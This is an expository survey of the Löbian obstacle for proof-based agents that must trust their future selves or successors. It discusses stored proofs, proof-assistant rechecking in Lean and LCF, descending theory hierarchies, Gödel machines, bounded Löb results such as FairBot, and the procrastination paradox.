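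Gadsby's results support Heck on the formal side. When a short program can check each F(n), T proves that every F(n) is provable exactly when it proves "if T is consistent, then every F(n) is true". For consistency itself, the quoted statement becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Artemov accepts that a trick routine can exploit an inconsistent theory's ability to prove everything. He therefore also requires a genuine mathematical argument for consistency behind the routine, and points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem depends on a similar informal judgement about which formula expresses consistency. Chow (2019), in *Forward*, suspected that results of this kind were old, though he had not worked through the details. Grobner finds much of the technical core in work Pavel Pudlák published in 1986.

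The agent's difficulty, whatever "consistency" means, is that selector proofs provide no general way to infer truth from provability, as Grobner states. Even weak arithmetic proves that, for every p and every φ, the sentence p:φ → φ is provable in T. So the agent can be sure today that it will be able to justify each proof that appears tomorrow. To conclude today that tomorrow's results will be true, it would have to move from the provability of p:φ → φ to p:φ → φ itself for every p at once, which again requires the reflection schema. Selector proofs therefore help an agent that already has a record to examine, but not one that is still deciding whether to leave the registers open.

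### Observations that cannot be repeated

A stored conclusion may also depend on something the agent saw. In the register example, suppose the screen shows 8 and 12, and the agent proves that the correct numbers are 2 and 6. It stores this conclusion, and then the screen goes blank. T alone does not prove that the correct numbers are 2 and 6, so the agent cannot recover the conclusion by searching through the proofs of T.

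If the agent also stored what the screen showed, it can repeat the reasoning. T proves "if the sum is 8 and the product is 12, the correct numbers are 2 and 6", and the agent relies on its memory only for the sum and the product. If it stored only the conclusion, it knows only that T and some past observation together implied that conclusion. To act on it, the agent needs both the reflection step and the assumption that the observation was accurate.

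Here the agent can lose truth as well as time. Suppose it misread the product as 15. It would then have proved, without any error of logic, that the correct numbers are 3 and 5, and writing them would cost 1,000 dollars. Rechecking the proof would not reveal the mistake. The best the agent can do is to store each observation separately from what it inferred, so that it can at least compare the observation with other evidence. (Agents that reason with probabilities have their own difficulties with forgotten evidence.)

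### Trusting a machine outside the agent

Memory is only one of the devices that can report a theorem to the agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for what they call naturalistic trust, meaning that if a machine elsewhere in the world runs T and reports a theorem, the agent should give that report as much weight as its own proof. The agent is itself a physical machine, and it is hard to see why the weight of a proof should depend on which hardware produced it.

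Suppose the agent has established that a machine prints only theorems of T, and the machine prints φ. The agent then knows □φ, just as it does when it finds φ in its own store. If the machine also prints the proof, the agent can check it. If not, the agent can infer φ by the reflection rule, provided that T and the agent's premises about the machine are sound about which proofs exist. Without the rule, the agent would oddly accept a ten-million-line proof after checking it, yet ignore a report from an identical checker that had just checked the same proof.

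The rule gives the agent naturalistic trust only in reports that have already arrived. If the agent wants to connect the printer to the pump, so that the pump starts whenever the machine prints that starting it is safe, it has to approve every possible printout in advance. That requires the schema, which brings back the Löbian obstacle.

### How proof assistants store their results

Proof assistants, which are programs for writing proofs a computer can check, have to store results on a large scale. Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s, kept theorems and discarded their proofs. In LCF a theorem is a value of a particular data type, and only the functions that carry out the rules of inference can create values of that type. The programming language enforces this restriction, so anything stored as a theorem must have come from a proof, even though nobody can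 inspect the steps any more. LCF uses a stored theorem φ directly in further proofs, without deriving □φ and then having to infer φ from it. The argument that this is safe is made by LCF's designers, outside the system.

Such a system must carry out every step using its basic rules, which can be slow. In *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, Harrison (1995) reports that some people believe this approach will never be efficient enough for large, complex proofs. The survey examines an alternative called reflection, which justifies shortcuts by reasoning about proofs in a second layer of logic.

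Milawa, which Jared Davis built at the University of Texas at Austin, takes this route and verifies its own extensions. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only small, primitive steps. A user can replace this with a checker that accepts larger steps, but first the current checker must accept a proof that everything the new one accepts also has a proof in primitive steps. The user can then repeat this with more powerful checkers. This is close to Wei Dai's suggestion about faster theorem provers, and it works because Milawa only has to show that the new checker's theorems are provable, not that provable sentences are true. Magnus Myreen and Davis later proved Milawa sound, down to the machine code that runs it, but they used a different proof assistant with a stronger logic.

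Lean, the leading proof assistant in mathematics, checks each proof with a small program called the kernel and stores the results in compiled files. People who build on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, usually download these files and use the theorems without checking them again, though they could recheck everything.

When more is at stake, people do recheck stored proofs. Lean's leanchecker tool reads the stored declarations and passes each one through the kernel again. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) explains that this detects checks that Lean skipped the first time, but not bugs in the kernel, since the same kernel does the rechecking. That project's replay also left out Mathlib and Lean's core library. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) replayed all 123,010 definitions and theorems on which its results depend,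 including those from the libraries, starting from nothing. The project then checked the proofs with nanoda, an independently written kernel, and used a tool called Comparator to confirm that the theorems proved were the ones intended.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also rechecked in November 2026. According to *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), a kernel replay accepted all 175,187 modules, and nanoda found no type-checking errors in 1,484,729 declarations. The audit did not repeat the replay, and it took Mathlib's compiled files from the official store. AI provers also recheck their own results. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that writes each proof it finds to a self-contained file, then runs that file through Lean to look for kernel errors and see which axioms it uses.

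Lean also has a command, native_decide, that comes close to naturalistic trust. It runs a compiled program and accepts the result without a kernel check. Mathlib does not allow proofs that use it, but evaluation outside the kernel can be a hundred to a thousand times faster, which matters for very large calculations. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) relies on the command and shows how it can fail. The project linked a toy checker to a library compiled from an earlier version of the checker's definition, and Lean then accepted a proof of False, a contradiction. The compiled program had answered correctly for the old definition, but Lean applied the answer to the new one. Replaying the stored proof through the kernel would not expose such an error, because the kernel does not repeat the evaluations. The project therefore reran about one per cent of its calculations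 by a route that bypasses the library, and produced a second proof in which the kernel evaluates every check.

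## What happens to plans that run over many steps?

Before a proof-based agent starts a twenty-step plan, it has to account for every choice the plan will require. It can work them all out in advance, leave them to later selves that reason in weaker and weaker theories, or replace its later self with a fixed program.

### Planning for every contingency

Suppose an agent makes one of 10 possible observations at each step. A full contingency plan lists an action for every possible sequence of observations, so the agent's later self only has to look up the right entry. The agent can prove in advance, for each entry, that the listed action is no worse than its fallback policy. It needs no reflection principle, because the plan does not depend on proofs its later self might find. It also has to prove that the machine will follow the list, but this is a fact about its program and hardware.

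The plan soon becomes too large to check. After 5 steps it has 100,000 branches, which a computer can check easily. After 20 steps it has 10²⁰, and a computer checking a billion branches a second would need more than 3,000 years. Each extra step multiplies the work by 10, so a computer a thousand times faster could check a plan only three steps longer in the same time.

The agent can sometimes merge branches. If the only thing that matters about the past is the water level in a tank, and the gauge distinguishes 100 levels, the agent has 100 situations to consider at each step, or 2,000 over 20 steps. This works less well for an agent that learns, because it may have learned different things about the pump from two histories that end at the same water level. With a contingency plan, today's agent must also solve every problem in advance, even though most will never come up.

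### Stepping down through weaker theories

An agent can justify leaving tomorrow's choice open if tomorrow's reasoner uses a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares describe a way of repeating this, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T₀ be ZFC, and form each further theory by adding the reflection schema for the theory below it:

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ together with □ₙφ → φ, for every φ

where □ₙ stands for provability in Tₙ. Löb's theorem does not block this, because each schema refers to a lower theory and never to the theory that contains it. Every theory in the series is consistent if one assumes ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove there is one. Logicians usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

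An agent that starts in T₇ can leave the next choice to a later self that reasons in T₆, because T₇ proves every instance of the schema for T₆. That later self can leave the following choice to one that reasons in T₅, and so on. Each reasoner only has to trust the theory immediately below its own. The T₆ reasoner may prove that leaving a choice to T₅ is safe, and the T₇ reasoner can already rely on whatever T₆ proves. After seven handovers the agent is reasoning in ZFC, at the bottom of the series. It can still take an action if it can prove the results directly, but it can no longer use this argument to leave anything to a later self.

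Fallenstein and Soares state this limit as seven rewrites and do not find the solution particularly satisfactory. They do not discuss agents that keep the same program, but the same limit follows from their model, which treats keeping the program as a choice like any other. For example, an agent's program could contain a countdown, so that it accepts proofs in T₇ on the first day, in T₆ on the second, and so on. This agent never rewrites itself, but it can justify only seven handovers from one day to the next. If it used T₇ every day, Löb's theorem would prevent it from justifying even the first. The limit is therefore on how many times the agent relies on a later choice, whether or not its code changes.

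Designers can start the countdown higher. An agent that makes one decision a second for a year needs about 31.5 million levels. The top theory takes hardly more space to write down than T₇, since the same recipe generates every level. But the designers have to choose the number of levels in advance, and an agent that runs longer than they expected will reach T₀ before it finishes its work.

The agent can also make the levels last longer by combining them with contingency plans. Suppose each reasoner plans the next 5 steps in full and then hands over to the next reasoner. Eight reasoners, from T₇ down to T₀, cover 40 steps and examine 800,000 branches in total. A single contingency plan for 40 steps would have 10⁴⁰ branches.

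Another drawback is that each later self can prove a little less than the one before. This rarely matters for ordinary mathematics, nearly all of which ZFC already covers, but it does matter for stored conclusions. Suppose the agent proved φ yesterday using the axioms that T₇ has and T₆ lacks. Today, reasoning in T₆, it can confirm that the stored proof obeys the rules of T₇. It still may not be able to accept φ, because T₆ cannot prove that T₇ is sound without also proving its own consistency. So an agent on a countdown can trust its future conclusions but not, in general, its past ones. (Fallenstein and Soares also describe a series of theories that never runs down, but it gives trust only in statements of a restricted logical form.)

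### Binding the later self

The agent can avoid the problem of trust by leaving its later self nothing to decide. Suppose it has to keep a tank filled for a year. It could replace itself with a fixed routine that starts the pump when the water falls below one mark and stops it when the water rises above a higher one. The agent can prove today that this routine works. It could instead keep its own program and use the routine as its fallback policy. Its later self would follow the routine unless it proved that something else was at least as good, such as pumping at night when electricity is cheaper.

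If T is sound and reasoning uses no time or resources, keeping its own program is at least as good for the agent as installing the routine, because its later self departs from the routine only when a true theorem supports the change. The designers can see this by reasoning outside T, but the agent cannot prove it, because it would have to infer that a departure is at least as good merely from the fact that a proof of this will exist. Under its rule of action, it can therefore install the routine but cannot keep its own program. If pumping at night would have saved 1,000 dollars over the year, the agent gives up that money to guard against mistakes that cannot occur when T is sound.

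People sometimes have better reasons to restrict their own future choices. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to make him steer onto the rocks. The agent tends to bind itself merely because it lacks a proof that its later self will act well, even when it has no evidence of a problem. This tendency is an inference from the agent's rule of action, and Fallenstein and Soares do not state it as a result.

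The more an agent still has to learn, the more it loses by binding itself to a fixed program. The Vingean principle, as MIRI summarises it, implies that an agent which insists on working out every response in advance cannot have a successor smarter than itself. But the agent can fix a program without predicting everything the program will do, just as a programmer can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without knowing which moves it will make. The agent therefore loses little if it can verify today the one property that matters, but much more if success depends on a method it has not yet discovered.

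The agent can also restrict its later self only partly. If it fits a relief valve that no program can override, it may be able to prove that no pump setting will burst the pipes. It can then leave the settings to its later self without trusting that self's proofs. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because T already proves that every available action is harmless. The later self can still use what it learns about running the pump efficiently, but it can't do anything the valve prevents, even when that would be useful, such as briefly raising the pressure to clear a blockage.

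### Agents that may continue, quit or explode

The countdown makes each later self weaker than the one before. In a toy model, an endless line of agents can sometimes trust one another while all reasoning in PA, but a small change to their programs can destroy this trust.

Call the agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, and think of them as one agent at successive times. Each can quit, explode or continue, and the payoffs for Aₙ are:

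Uₙ(quit) = 0

Uₙ(explode) = −10

Uₙ(continue) = 2⁻ⁿ + the payoff of Aₙ₊₁

If every agent continues, A₀ receives 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. In general, Aₙ receives 2¹⁻ⁿ if it and all later agents continue. If A₃ explodes after the first three agents have continued, A₀ receives 1 + ½ + ¼ − 10 = −8.25 and would have done better to quit. Since exploding is each agent's own worst option, the sensible outcome is for all of them to continue forever.

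Each agent chooses its action by going through a finite list of pairs, each made up of an action and a utility level u, starting with the highest u. For each pair, the agent checks whether PA proves that the action yields at least u. It takes the first action that passes this check, or a default action if none does. The model assumes that the agent can always find out whether a proof exists, which no real program can do in general.

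Suppose Aₙ₊₁ first asks whether exploding yields at least 0. Exploding yields −10, so PA could prove this only if it were inconsistent and therefore proved everything. PA is consistent, so Aₙ₊₁ finds no proof and moves on. But Aₙ has to establish this within PA, which cannot prove its own consistency. PA therefore does not rule out that Aₙ₊₁ explodes, which would leave Aₙ with 2⁻ⁿ − 10, or −9 at best. So Aₙ finds no proof that continuing yields more than −9, though it can easily prove that quitting yields 0. If its list includes any level above −9 and no higher than 0, it quits, which in the case of A₀ means giving up a payoff of 2. The same happens if Aₙ₊₁ first asks about exploding at any other level above −10.

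Now suppose each agent first asks whether continuing yields at least some level below 2¹⁻ⁿ, and PA can prove that all the agents do this. Let C be the sentence "every agent continues". All the agents will continue, by the following argument.

1. Suppose □C, so that PA proves every agent continues. PA then also proves that continuing yields 2¹⁻ⁿ for each agent Aₙ.
2. Every agent therefore gets the answer yes to its first question, and so every agent continues. Hence C is true if □C is true.
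3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so PA ⊢ □C → C.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ C.

Löb's theorem helps the agents here. They do not need the whole reflection schema, because PA proves the one fact about later agents that their plan depends on. Step 2 works only because each agent asks about continuing first. If an agent asked about exploding first, PA could not rule out that it would stop there and explode.

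A less dangerous question can safely come first. Suppose Aₙ₊₁ first asks whether quitting yields at least some level above 0, and then asks about continuing. The correct answer to the first question is no, but again PA cannot prove that Aₙ₊₁ will get that answer. Even if Aₙ₊₁ did quit, though, Aₙ would still have the 2⁻ⁿ it earned by continuing, so Aₙ can justify continuing as long as it asks for no more than 2⁻ⁿ.

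The payoffs and the theory are the same in all these versions, so whether the plan succeeds depends entirely on the order of the questions. This makes the Löbian argument a fragile basis for long plans. It is especially hard to apply to an agent whose proposals come from an untrusted suggester, because the suggester may begin with a dangerous action.

### The Gödel machine, which carries on by default

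Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent that does not have to justify carrying on. Its initial software includes a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and could be an ordinary learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the searcher itself), the known facts about the environment, and the machine's utility function. It looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it is better than leaving the software as it is. Schmidhuber calls the statement it has to prove the target theorem. In simplified notation, it is

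u(switch now) > u(carry on)

where u is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite any part of the software, including the searcher. Until then it carries on as before.

The machine can switch now or keep searching, and the value of searching on includes the value of any better program it might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove what he calls the global optimality theorem, which says that whenever the machine switches, switching at that moment has a higher utility than waiting for an alternative. If a later switch made waiting just as good, the target theorem would be false, and the searcher could not have proved it, assuming the axioms are consistent.

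That assumption is not always strong enough. A consistent theory can prove false statements, as PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" does. Consistency is enough if a finite calculation could settle which option is better, because a theory that proved the wrong answer would also prove the right one and contradict itself. In other cases the argument needs the axioms to be sound.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever switch. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that in some pathological environments it would never prove a target theorem. He does not consider this a worry, since humans could not do much either if no proof exists.

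Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problem extends well beyond pathological cases. They describe the Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to turn itself into another Gödel machine. Staying the same is the special case in which the two machines are identical. Switching to a different Gödel machine that uses the same theory runs into the usual Löbian obstacle.

The fallback policy of carrying on adds a further difficulty. If the machine's theory were inconsistent, its checker would accept a proof in favour of any policy, and the searcher might happen to propose the best one. The machine cannot prove that its theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out this outcome. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that it cannot prove any action strictly better than carrying on. An agent whose fallback is to leave a pump switched off avoids this difficulty because it knows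 what its fallback will achieve.

One of Schmidhuber's examples shows that their conclusion is too sweeping. He imagines an environment in which the best strategy is to press a lever repeatedly, while the machine's initial software is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose each press earns 1 and the machine has 1,000 steps left. Switching to a program that presses the lever at every step earns 1,000. Continuing the set-up wastes at least one step, so it cannot earn more than 999, even if the machine finds the best policy immediately afterwards. The machine can prove that switching earns more without having to prove that its theory is consistent.

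Suppose the searcher has found only a program that earns 900. If the set-up phase will last for all 1,000 steps and the searcher will find nothing better, carrying on earns 0. But unless the machine can work out in advance what its searcher will find, it cannot rule out that carrying on will earn 999, so it does not switch. Neither paper gives the exact threshold for switching, but the two arguments together suggest that a machine that knows nothing more about its later choices can prove a switch is better only if the new program earns more than the best possible policy would earn after the delay, which in this example is 999 out of 1,000.

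Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine switches as soon as it can prove that switching will not make things worse. This helps only when the two options are exactly equal, since the machine still has to prove that carrying on would not be better. Fallenstein and Soares also use ≥ for their own agents, and they expect that such an agent would find it very difficult to prove anything if its fallback were to keep reasoning.

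A Gödel machine may also bind itself to one course of action. Schmidhuber notes that it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, in environments where the best strategy is to repeat one action forever as quickly as possible. He calls such environments uninteresting and expects that in many cases the machine will keep its searcher and only make parts of it faster. But changes that keep the searcher are harder to justify, because the machine will go on searching for proofs whether or not it makes the change, so it has to compare two futures that both depend on what it will later prove.

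Schmidhuber expects small changes to be easier to justify than complete rewrites. In his example, it is 8.00 pm, a machine-controlled agent has nothing in its fridge, and the shops close at 8.30. The machine should change its plans just enough to set off now, and leave the route details and all of tomorrow's actions for later. It may well be easy to prove that this will get the agent food tonight. But the target theorem compares utility over the rest of the machine's life, so the proof also has to cover what the machine will do tomorrow, both if it goes to the shop tonight and if it stays at home.

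## Does the obstacle remain when the agent has limited time to think?

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but a physical machine can only check proofs up to some length before it has to act. Suppose tomorrow's self rejects every proof longer than n symbols, and write □[n]φ for "φ has a proof in T of at most n symbols". To rely on that later self, today's agent doesn't need the whole reflection schema. It needs only

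□[n]φ → φ

for each φ on which its later self might act. As with a stored theorem whose proof length is on record, T can prove this for every φ and every n that the designers fix in advance, by checking finitely many strings. A limit on length therefore turns an impossibility into a question of cost.

### What a certificate of consistency costs

The simplest case is φ = (0 = 1). The agent then has to prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction, which logicians write as Con(n). A certificate for n is a proof of Con(n) in T. If T is consistent, one certificate lists every string of up to n symbols and confirms that none of them proves 0 = 1. Even for n = 100, this list is far too long to write out.

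Pavel Pudlák found a far shorter certificate in 1986, explained in his *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998). A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, so one partial definition of truth covers them all, as in the selector proof of PA's consistency. Using that definition, T proves that every line is true in proofs of up to 1 symbol, then up to 2, and so on up to n. The last line therefore cannot be 0 = 1. For PA and the set theory ZF, the length of the whole argument is at most polynomial in n, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds it. Pudlák later reduced the length to a constant multiple of n for a large class of theories with finitely many axioms.

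The certificate can't be much shorter than this. Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that its length is at least n^ε, for some ε greater than 0 that depends on the theory. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) sketches the argument, which adapts Gödel's. The argument uses a sentence D that amounts to "D has no proof of at most m symbols". If D had such a proof, T could verify it, and T would be inconsistent. So every proof of D has more than m symbols. But T can derive D in a few lines from Con(n), if n is large enough to cover both the supposed proof of D and its verification. A certificate for n must therefore be at least about m symbols long. For example, if verifying a proof took the square of its length, a budget of a trillion symbols would need a certificate of at least about a million symbols.

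Pudlák proved the best lower bound, a constant multiple of n/(log n)², for a logic with an extra rule for naming objects. Ignoring constant factors, the shortest certificate for proofs of up to a trillion symbols is between about 600 million and a trillion symbols long. Certifying tomorrow's reasoning can therefore take about as many symbols as the longest proof the agent will accept tomorrow.

That is still worthwhile if tomorrow's self has a lot to do, since one certificate covers every proof within the limit. It also appears to take little work compared with finding proofs. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols, and thought that a time proportional to n or n² might be possible. Buss points out that this would imply P = NP and argues that such speed is implausible because finding mathematical truths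 is inherently hard, though no one has proved it impossible.

### Weaker and stronger later selves

The length of the required proof changes if tomorrow's self reasons in a different theory. If today's theory proves that tomorrow's is consistent, as ZFC does for PA, the agent only has to substitute n into that general statement to show that tomorrow's theory proves no contradiction in n symbols or fewer. The length of this proof grows with the number of digits in n, so a limit of a trillion symbols adds only about 40 binary digits.

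An agent probably needs much more computation to trust a later self with stronger axioms. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, conjectures that if T proves the consistency of S, then the certificates in which S shows that T has no contradiction with a proof of length n or less grow faster than any polynomial in n. Proving this would also prove P ≠ NP, which is still open. Timothy Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) illustrates the conjecture with an imaginary reader, Ulphia, for whom only statements about proofs of feasible length are meaningful. Ulphia trusts a weak system and wants to know whether to search for a contradiction in PA. Any certificate she could read would rule out only contradictions whose proofs are much shorter than the certificate, so it might not persuade her to stop looking. An agent that expects its later self to adopt stronger axioms would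 have the same problem.

### From consistency to truth

Pudlák's argument establishes more than consistency, which alone does not show that an action is safe. It shows that every line of every proof within the limit, including the last, is true by the truth definition. For each sentence φ of limited complexity, T also proves that φ is true by this definition exactly when φ holds. Together these two results give □[n]φ → φ, and the same certificate works for all the sentences involved.

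The limit on complexity matters because, by Tarski's theorem, T can't define truth for all of its own sentences. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (Pudlák, 2020) distinguishes local reflection, which concerns one sentence at a time, from uniform reflection, which covers a whole class in a single statement. T can state uniform reflection only for a class of sentences whose truth it can define. Limiting proofs to n symbols supplies such a class, since φ is the last line of its own proof and so has at most n symbols too.

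The agent needs the uniform kind because tomorrow's observation and action are still unknown. The sentences that compare each action with the fallback have the same form and differ only in the numbers they mention. Those numbers must also fit within n symbols. This limit does not make the agent less safe, because if an observation is too long to mention in a proof of n symbols, tomorrow's self will find no acceptable proof about it and will follow its fallback policy.

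Pudlák (2016) also studies a narrower finite reflection principle, for sentences asserting that a number of limited size has some easily checked property, such as "x has a factor below 1,000". Con(n) is the special case in which the sentence is 0 = 1, so even this narrow form of trust requires a proof at least about as long as a proof of Con(n).

Although T has a certificate for every n, when T is PA the certificates can't be combined into a single proof that covers all lengths. Artemov (2025) explains why in *Non-Compact Proofs*. The truth definition becomes more complex as n grows, and reasoning about it takes further instances of the induction axiom. The certificates together therefore need infinitely many axioms, but a single proof can use only finitely many. Gadsby observed that if PA could prove that all the certificates fit within some finite part of PA, then PA would prove the general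 statement, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

The agent can, however, prove very briefly that a certificate exists. Either T is inconsistent and proves everything, or T is consistent and listing all strings of up to n symbols yields a certificate. The length of this argument is roughly proportional to the number of digits in n, while the certificate itself takes at least n^ε symbols. To use the short argument, the agent would have to infer Con(n) from "Con(n) is provable", which is the Löbian obstacle again. The reflection rule permits this inference, so it gives the agent a very short certificate. But that certificate covers only proofs that do not use the rule, so it doesn't justify trusting a later self that also has the rule.

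### Löb's theorem with a limit on length

Even if an agent needs □[n]φ → φ only for the few sentences that matter to its plan, it can have a short proof of the conditional only when φ itself has a short proof. This follows from keeping track of lengths in the proof of Löb's theorem. If □[n]φ → φ has a proof so short that T can verify a proof of about that length within n symbols, then φ already has a proof of at most about n symbols. Friedman's lower bound is the case φ = (0 = 1). The same applies to "this action is safe" when the action is dangerous. A sound T cannot prove that sentence, so the conditional for it has no such short proof.

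Andrew Critch proved a version for a whole family of statements at once in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as a claim about what a program will do if it searches all proofs of up to k symbols. Let f(k) be a length limit that grows with k. Suppose T proves that, for every k above some starting point,

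□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k).

Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold k̂, provided that f grows fast enough.

How fast f must grow depends on the proof expansion function e(m), Critch's name for the number of symbols T needs to prove that a given proof of m symbols exists. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed any constant multiple of e(c · log k). The logarithm appears because a single proof of fixed length covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds only enough symbols to write k down. In standard systems e is at most polynomial, so f(k) = k easily meets the condition. The theorem shows that k̂ exists but does not give its value.

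Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read its opponent's source code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with limit k cooperates with a copy of itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, each copy finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication for every k from FairBot's source code, so by Critch's theorem the two copies cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch adds in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that if the limit includes a small allowance for the size of the opponent's program, two FairBots with different limits also cooperate once both limits are large enough.

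Critch had been suspicious of the common belief that bounded agents would show the strange behaviour that Löb's theorem predicts, because he had never seen a satisfactory proof. Pudlák's results did not quite supply one, since these agents' programs refer to the lengths of proofs about the agents themselves. Critch concludes that the behaviour does not depend on unlimited computing power.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes Critch's theorem as a solution to the Löbian obstacle that "leans into Löb". The theorem is a solution only for facts that finding a proof makes true. FairBot can establish that its copy cooperates because finding the proof makes the copy cooperate, much as the endless line of agents could establish that all of them would continue. Whether a pump will burst a pipe does not depend on whether anyone finds a proof that it won't. For facts like that,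 Critch's theorem gives the agent no extra trust. It shows that the agent can't give one general proof that its bounded search is reliable for all large limits unless it can already prove the conclusions.

### The unreliable autonomous car

Alex Flint's forum post *agency and the unreliable autonomous car* describes a car for which a self-fulfilling proof is harmful. The car can take a fast route and arrive at 1 pm or a slow route and arrive at 2 pm. It lists sentences that give an arrival time for each route, shuffles them, and tries to prove each in turn, checking only proofs of up to a million characters. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in the proven sentence.

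By chance, the first sentence, S, is "if the car takes the fast route it arrives at 3 pm, and if it takes the slow route it arrives at 2 pm". The car knows its own program, so it can reason that if S has a proof within the limit, it will find the proof, take the slow route and arrive at 2 pm. The second half of S would then be true. The first half would also be true, because the car would not take the fast route and formal logic counts a conditional with a false first part as true. The car can therefore conclude that if S has a proof within the limit, S is true. Flint applies Löb's theorem to conclude that the car will prove S and take the slow route.

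One reader objected that Löb's theorem requires a system with proofs of unbounded length, and so cannot apply to a car that finds only proofs of up to a million characters. Flint replied that the bounded case is "a bit more finicky" and referred to Critch's paper, which he had not studied closely. (The exchange also led Flint to correct the algorithm, with thanks to a reader called JBlack. In the first version the car looked for a proof that each sentence was consistent with its model of the world, which by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it could never find.)

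The objection is right about Flint's use of the theorem. The car has shown only that □[1,000,000]S → S, while Löb's theorem needs □S → S. T proves the bounded conditional for every sentence, even for 0 = 1, so proving it cannot be enough to make S provable. But the limit applies only to the car's search, and T still has proofs of every length. The car can also give a short proof of the bounded conditional, just by describing its program and the roads. Because that proof is short, the finite version of Löb's theorem implies that S has a proof whose length depends mainly on the complexity of the description and hardly at all on the limit. If this proof of S fits within a million characters, the car finds it and takes the slow route.

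Neither Flint nor Critch works out whether a million characters is enough for this car, so the reader could be right about that number. Even so, a length limit doesn't solve the problem. Critch's theorem implies that the car takes the slow route for every limit above some threshold, so giving it more time to think will not help. A low enough limit would prevent the mistake, but it might also prevent the car from proving anything useful.

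### Trust within a known budget

An agent that knows its later self's limit can avoid some of the losses caused by the Löbian obstacle. In the register example with hundred-digit numbers, the agent locked the registers because it could not check every possible screen. Now suppose that its later self accepts only proofs of up to a million symbols. If today's agent can produce a certificate for that limit, it can prove that its later self will never write numbers that lose money. The certificate's length depends on the limit, not on the number of possible screens. The agent can then leave the registers open, and it will earn the 20 dollars if its later self finds a proof within the limit.

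The certificate covers the later self's reasoning only if its proofs stay within the length limit. It doesn't cover tomorrow's problem if that problem needs a proof of two million symbols, which exceeds the limit. An agent that might extend its own limit has to certify the larger limit first.

Today's agent also has a limit, and the certificate must fit within it. Suppose a certificate is ten times as long as the limit it covers. An agent that can handle a trillion symbols today can then certify a self that handles 100 billion tomorrow, which can certify one that handles 10 billion the day after, and after twelve days the limit is down to one symbol. If a certificate were half as long as the limit it covers, each day's self could certify a successor with the same limit, and this could continue indefinitely. The known bounds don't settle which case is closer for a theory like ZFC, because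 they leave the constants open. Friedman wanted exact figures for systems close to actual mathematical practice when he began this work in 1979, and in a 2017 mailing-list message, *Goedel's Second*, he still called the situation with "hard numbers" rather unclear.

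## What goes wrong if the agent is given full trust in its later self?

If the designers of a proof-based agent add the missing reflection schema to its theory T as an axiom, so that the agent trusts whatever its later self proves in the same theory, the resulting theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this holds for any theory that contains the schema for itself, although the diagonal lemma does yield an extension of ZFC that contains it.

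A contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. Gottlob Frege worked for years in an inconsistent system of logic before Bertrand Russell pointed out the contradiction in a 1902 letter. Designers might therefore hope that an agent with an inconsistent system would still behave well, but Fallenstein and Soares give a counterexample, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent makes a terrible decision by reasoning that looks sensible.

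### The button

An agent's only goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each time step the agent can press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same, and it faces exactly the same situation at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or wait again. It will wait again only if it has found an argument that the button will still get pressed eventually. Since the agent trusts its own arguments, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it is fine to wait now.

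So the agent waits. At the next step nothing has changed and the same argument applies, so it waits again, and it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares name the paradox after people who keep putting off work, but unlike them, the agent gains nothing from the delay. It waits because its rule allows any action it can prove to be at least as good as its fallback policy.

### The formal version

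Fallenstein and Soares turn this into a case of their suggester-verifier agent. There is one possible observation, so the agent learns nothing from one step to the next, and there are two actions. Writing V for the expected utility of an action, their definitions are:

V(press) = 1

V(wait) = V(whatever the program does at the next step)

The fallback policy is to press. The agent may wait only if its checker accepts a proof in T that V(wait) ≥ V(press), which means V(wait) ≥ 1. If T contains the reflection schema for itself, the suggester can supply that proof:

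1. The program shows that at the next step the agent will either press, or wait because its checker has accepted a proof of V(wait) ≥ 1.
2. If it presses, the next step is worth 1.
3. If it waits, then □(V(wait) ≥ 1). By the schema, V(wait) ≥ 1, so the next step is again worth at least 1.
4. The next step is worth at least 1 in both cases, and V(wait) is defined as the value of the next step. So V(wait) ≥ 1.

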